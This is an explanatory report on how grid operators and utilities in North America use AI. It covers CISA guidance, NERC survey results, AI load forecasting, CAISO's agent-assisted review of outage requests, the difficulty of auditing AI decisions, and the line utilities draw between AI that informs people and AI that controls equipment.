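The guidance from CISA and its partners is also voluntary, but it is more specific than the white paper about what AI should not do. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They also ask companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

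Before buying an AI tool, a company should ask whether an established technology would do the job. If it goes ahead, it should test the tool away from live equipment, then on realistic systems not in production, and only then on the production system. CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI tool, so the tool has no permanent way into the network. This suits a forecasting tool or an alarm assistant, but active control needs some path for commands to return.

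A company may also acquire AI unintentionally. CISA notes that vendors are building it into their devices, including models that predict grid frequency, and that some devices need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to demand a list of the software components, notification when the vendor learns that its AI can give improper advice, and the ability to turn off AI features.

### Auditing a decision that nobody can replay

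CISA warns that regulators may require an audit trail that is difficult to produce for AI decisions. More than 1,800 companies keep evidence that they comply with over 100 NERC standards, and auditors examine all of it or a sample. An auditor can read a relay's setting and test whether the relay operates at that setting. A language model is harder to audit because developers usually build in some randomness, so asking the same question twice may produce different answers.

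It recommends logging a tool's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and identifying the tool separately from any person in the records. Such a log can show what the tool recommended and, if it includes approvals, who accepted the advice, but not whether that person checked it. An approval two seconds after a complicated recommendation would suggest that they didn't.

In its 2024 comments, NERC also suggested that AI could assess routine compliance while staff review the cases it flags. If the AI missed a violation, staff might not see it.

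## What do utilities let AI do, and what do they reserve for people?

For its 2024 white paper, NERC asked companies to rate their adoption of AI in various tasks from 0 ("will not use") to 5 ("in production"). The 47 responses averaged 2.83 for load forecasting and 1.08 for switching orders, the written steps for isolating equipment. No respondent had gone past testing AI for switching orders.

Companies chose whether to respond, and those interested in AI probably did so more often, so the survey may overstate adoption. The 2.83 average for AI forecasts also doesn't show how far along a typical company was, because it would be almost the same if 27 companies had AI in production and 20 refused to use it at all. The gap between the two tasks is more reliable. If all 47 companies answered both questions, about 16 of them would have to change their answers from one end of the scale to the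 other to close it.

Six grid operators, including CAISO, ERCOT and Britain's National ESO, exchanged information in September 2024. Most were still exploring AI and machine learning for operations, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from ISON, a network of grid operators.

### Forecasts that nobody reads first

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, spent five years on research before it put deep neural networks into production for load forecasting in October 2023. Verdict reports that it kept its old model and would drop it once staff were confident in the new one. Running both lets the company soon check which forecast was closer to the meter readings.

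Other companies are moving in the same direction. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, has partnered with Google. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls this a "shift toward AI-driven forecasting". ERCOT links machine learning to more accurate and reliable forecasts. PJM was more cautious in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a symposium paper on its own experiments. PJM wrote that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and listed five requirements for deploying AI and keeping it working.

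People don't approve every load forecast before it affects the grid. In a real-time market, software takes the latest forecast, works out the cheapest combination of power plants that respects the grid's limits, and sends the plants new output targets, typically every five minutes. Phipps, who heads grid operations at CAISO, writes in *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability* that improvements to its market software have reduced the need for manual action. Where a neural network produces the forecast, a learned model already influences generation without anyone's approval, although a conventional program sets the output targets.

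That program and the automation behind it make the arrangement reasonably safe. If a forecast for the next five minutes is 200 megawatts too high, the market software orders too much generation, the frequency rises slightly, and automatic generation control starts to reduce output within seconds. A large error in a day-ahead forecast is more dangerous because it can leave too few plants ready to run, but operators hold reserves against it and have hours to notice.

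### How CAISO reviews outages with AI

The best-documented change since the survey is at CAISO, which uses language models to help review outage requests. Most of these requests are for planned maintenance, so a headline such as Slashdot's *California Set To Become First US State To Manage Power Outages* overstates what the system can do.

CAISO reviews these outage requests as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026). Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the software company that built the AI system. He says staff spend about 40 hours on each day's outages. Divided among the 700 new requests alone, that is about three and a half minutes each.

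*Inside CAISO's Journey to Efficiency and Reliability with AI* (Gopinathan, Thakur and Rahimi, 2025) describes how CAISO reviews an outage request in several stages. CAISO first checks the request 90 to 120 days ahead and denies it if information is missing. Staff review it again at 45 to 75 days, then approve or deny it 7 to 14 days before the work. They review any later changes, verify each outage the day before it starts, and manage it in real time. During this process they fill in an "outage card", which records the equipment, the work and any special limits that apply while the equipment is out.

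OATI's Genie system runs mostly the night before an outage. It collects the next day's requests, the relevant operating procedures and CAISO's market data, then produces a report of missing or inconsistent entries and of outages that need special attention. Gopinathan and colleagues describe two of the agents that find these problems.

One agent scans the free-text notes for keywords. An engineer might write "nomo" or "NG" for a nomogram, a rule that limits combinations of flows, so that more power on one path means less is allowed on another. The agent uses a dictionary to recognize the abbreviation and correct misspellings. A language model then compares the notes with the card and flags a mismatch if the notes mention a nomogram that the card doesn't list.

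The other agent looks for precedents. It converts the card into a list of numbers that represents its content, finds the past outages with the most similar lists, and uses a language model to compare them. For example, if a generator had to shut down during three earlier outages of the same line and the new card doesn't mention it, the agent can flag the omission.

Precedents help only if the old records were right, and new equipment has none of its own.

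By 2026, Genie also had an Advisor Agent that answers questions about procedures and past data, with citations, and a Recon Agent that continuously monitors critical outages and sends alerts. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents", but these combine analysis, monitoring and advice. They are autonomous in the sense that an event can start them without a request from a person. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority.

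CAISO's priorities follow the same pattern. Of the eight uses it considered in 2025, it gave high priority to the nightly review and to answering questions about outage cards. It gave low priority only to having Genie create the cards.

### What eight minutes a night leaves out

Genie analyzes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. Khuhro reports that finding a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes. These results come from a talk that CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan gave at an engineering conference in Montreal in 2026, but OATI, which sells Genie, made them public.

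CAISO's statements are more restrained than OATI's description, "live control room, in production". CAISO's 2025 slides with OATI include a notice that it can't endorse any product as a matter of policy. In December 2025, its *CEO Report* (2025) still called the system an "innovative pilot program". The *California ISO 2026 Year in Review* (2026) lists "artificial intelligence readiness" among CAISO's control center investments and says these investments positioned the company to adopt future technology.

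Speed was also the easiest thing to measure. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that CAISO chose review time as its first measure of success and, in July 2025, was still working out how long a review took without AI. OATI had held sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff, and operators were testing four agents one at a time to find errors in each. Gopinathan and colleagues listed accuracy among the things still to evaluate, and Khuhro's account a year later gives no error rate.

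The missing number matters most for problems that Genie fails to flag. When asked at the Montreal session how to test for these, the panel recommended comparing AI with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defense. But people provide that defense only if they read the unflagged requests as carefully as before, and much of the time saved is likely to come from reading them less. If Genie flags 50 requests out of 500, a mistake in the other 450 may go unnoticed until it reaches the real-time desk. CAISO could measure how often Genie misses problems by having engineers review a random sample of unflagged requests without seeing its report.

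CAISO already publishes this kind of figure for conventional software. Its contingency analysis simulates more than 10,000 possible failures in each run. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026) reports that the monthly average of unsolved cases ranged from about 1 to 3.6 in 2025. Unsolved cases are easier to count than wrong answers, but the committee's members can at least see whether the tool is getting better or worse.

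The same February 2026 slides describe what CAISO leaves to people once the reviews are finished. A revised procedure clarifies when a crew needs spoken approval from the coordinator on shift before starting a planned outage. Another covers software warnings that the grid may be insecure. If operators can't show within 15 minutes that a warning is false, they start corrective action, but at that stage they may not take the most drastic step, cutting off customers.

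### What executives want from it

Utility executives have mostly praised AI as a tool for their staff. In July 2025, Gopinathan told MIT Technology Review that AI was transforming other industries but that "we haven't seen many examples of it being used in our industry". According to GovTech, Khaled Abdul-Rahman, CAISO's chief information and technology officer, said in a statement on the pilot that the modernization program exists to give operators "the best tools available". His colleague Nambiar called for a "balanced approach" to AI's risks in *Artificial intelligence exploring its use in grid modernization*.

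*The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (2025) links transparency to both trust and efficiency in grid operations. Venkat Tirupati, an ERCOT vice president responsible for grid transformation, presented it with a colleague at an AI conference on February 25, 2025.

A CAISO senior adviser, apparently Gopinathan, expressed the clearest wish for more AI autonomy, in the same month as his other remarks. "I don't want to overhype it," he said, but he could see a world "where AI agents are able to do a lot more". OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur expected Genie to have hundreds of agents eventually, though he was describing his own company's product. Neither man asked for AI that operates equipment. At the 2026 panel, EPRI's Vikas Singhvi again presented a control room in which people keep manual control.

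CAISO handled a stretch of heat, lightning and wildfires in an otherwise fairly moderate summer. Phipps credited contingency analysis every five minutes, better market software, fire maps with live cameras, and a stronger mix of experienced staff, and he didn't describe any of these as AI.

Even so, EPRI's Jeremy Renshaw told Utility Dive that executives who were skeptical of AI as recently as five years ago are now using it in "innovative projects". DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), a notice for a CAISO and OATI session in February 2026, described the market-ready applications up to then as "low-hanging fruit", such as customer chatbots and forecasting. OATI sponsored the session and had an interest in making its own product look different, but the description fits the 2024 survey.

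### Money from Washington, questions from New York

The US Energy Department is pushing utilities to go further. Its Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science and energy, funds tools for managing grid operations, supporting operators in real time and speeding up interconnection studies (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). These studies determine whether a new plant or large customer can safely connect to the grid. Federal money makes it cheaper for a utility to try a tool, but the utility is still responsible for the results.

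In an audit of utilities' AI use, New York regulators cite the risk of a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). They are concerned that using AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. Dependency can grow even when AI has no authority to act. For instance, CAISO's engineers could lose the habit of doing the nightly review by hand.

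Many companies may not be ready for such an audit. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said in October 2026 that most utilities would be unable to trace which data an AI system had used, what it had done with them, and why. This is one person's judgment, and no survey supports it. But Wilden also reports that uneven or unauditable results are limiting wider use. A utility that can't reconstruct how a bad recommendation came about can't tell whether the cause was old data, a change in the model, or a reviewer who overlooked a warning, so it doesn't know what to fix.

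### Where the line falls

The table uses NERC's three modes where they apply.

| Use of AI | When | Mode | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning studies (EPRI's Raphson) | Years to days ahead | AI runs the study, an engineer approves it | Prototype |
| Load forecasting | Days to minutes ahead | Decision support, but software may use the forecast directly | In production at some companies |
| Switching orders | Usually written ahead of the work | AI would draft, people would carry out | No survey respondent past testing in 2024 |
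| Outage review (CAISO) | Mostly the night before | Decision support | In production, according to OATI |
| Monitoring of critical outages (CAISO) | Real time | Decision support | Part of the same system |
| Questions about alarms (EPRI's aLLarMa) | Real time | Decision support, with some suggested actions | Public demonstration |
| Proposing corrective actions (Pacific Northwest) | Real time | Co-pilot | Research |
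| Emergency control by reinforcement learning | Seconds | Active control | Research |

Whether utilities use AI for a task depends on more than whether the task belongs to planning or operations. CAISO has an agent that monitors outages in real time. Yet the companies in the survey had hardly started to use AI for switching orders, which staff can write and check well before the work begins. A wrong step in a switching order can kill a technician or, as in Arizona in 2011, start a blackout.

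The distinction between AI that informs and AI that acts fits these cases better. It still doesn't explain forecasting, where a model's output can change generation without a person's review, or Raphson, which acts freely but only on a simulated grid. The important factor seems to be how many independent checks remain between the AI's output and the equipment. A forecast passes through market software and automatic generation control. Reviewers and the real-time desk can still catch a mistake in CAISO's nightly report. Only the people who review and carry out a switching order can catch a mistake in it, and direct control might have no check at all.

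Developers can add checks that don't depend on an operator's alertness. Pacific Northwest has designed agents that look for overloads, choose a corrective action and run a conventional contingency analysis before recommending it. The analysis can rule out an action that would overload another line, even if the language model's explanation is persuasive. It can't detect errors in the network model, and Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest warned the Montreal audience that stale data could lead to invalid answers and even cascading failures.

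No North American utility or grid operator is publicly known to have let a learned model open breakers, set generator output or change relay settings on the bulk power system by itself. Companies keep many details of their control systems secret, so an unannounced trial is possible. Such a trial would most likely be on a local network or at a battery site, where a mistake would affect fewer customers. Siemens' Active Network Management may be the closest public example, though much of its control may be rule-based.
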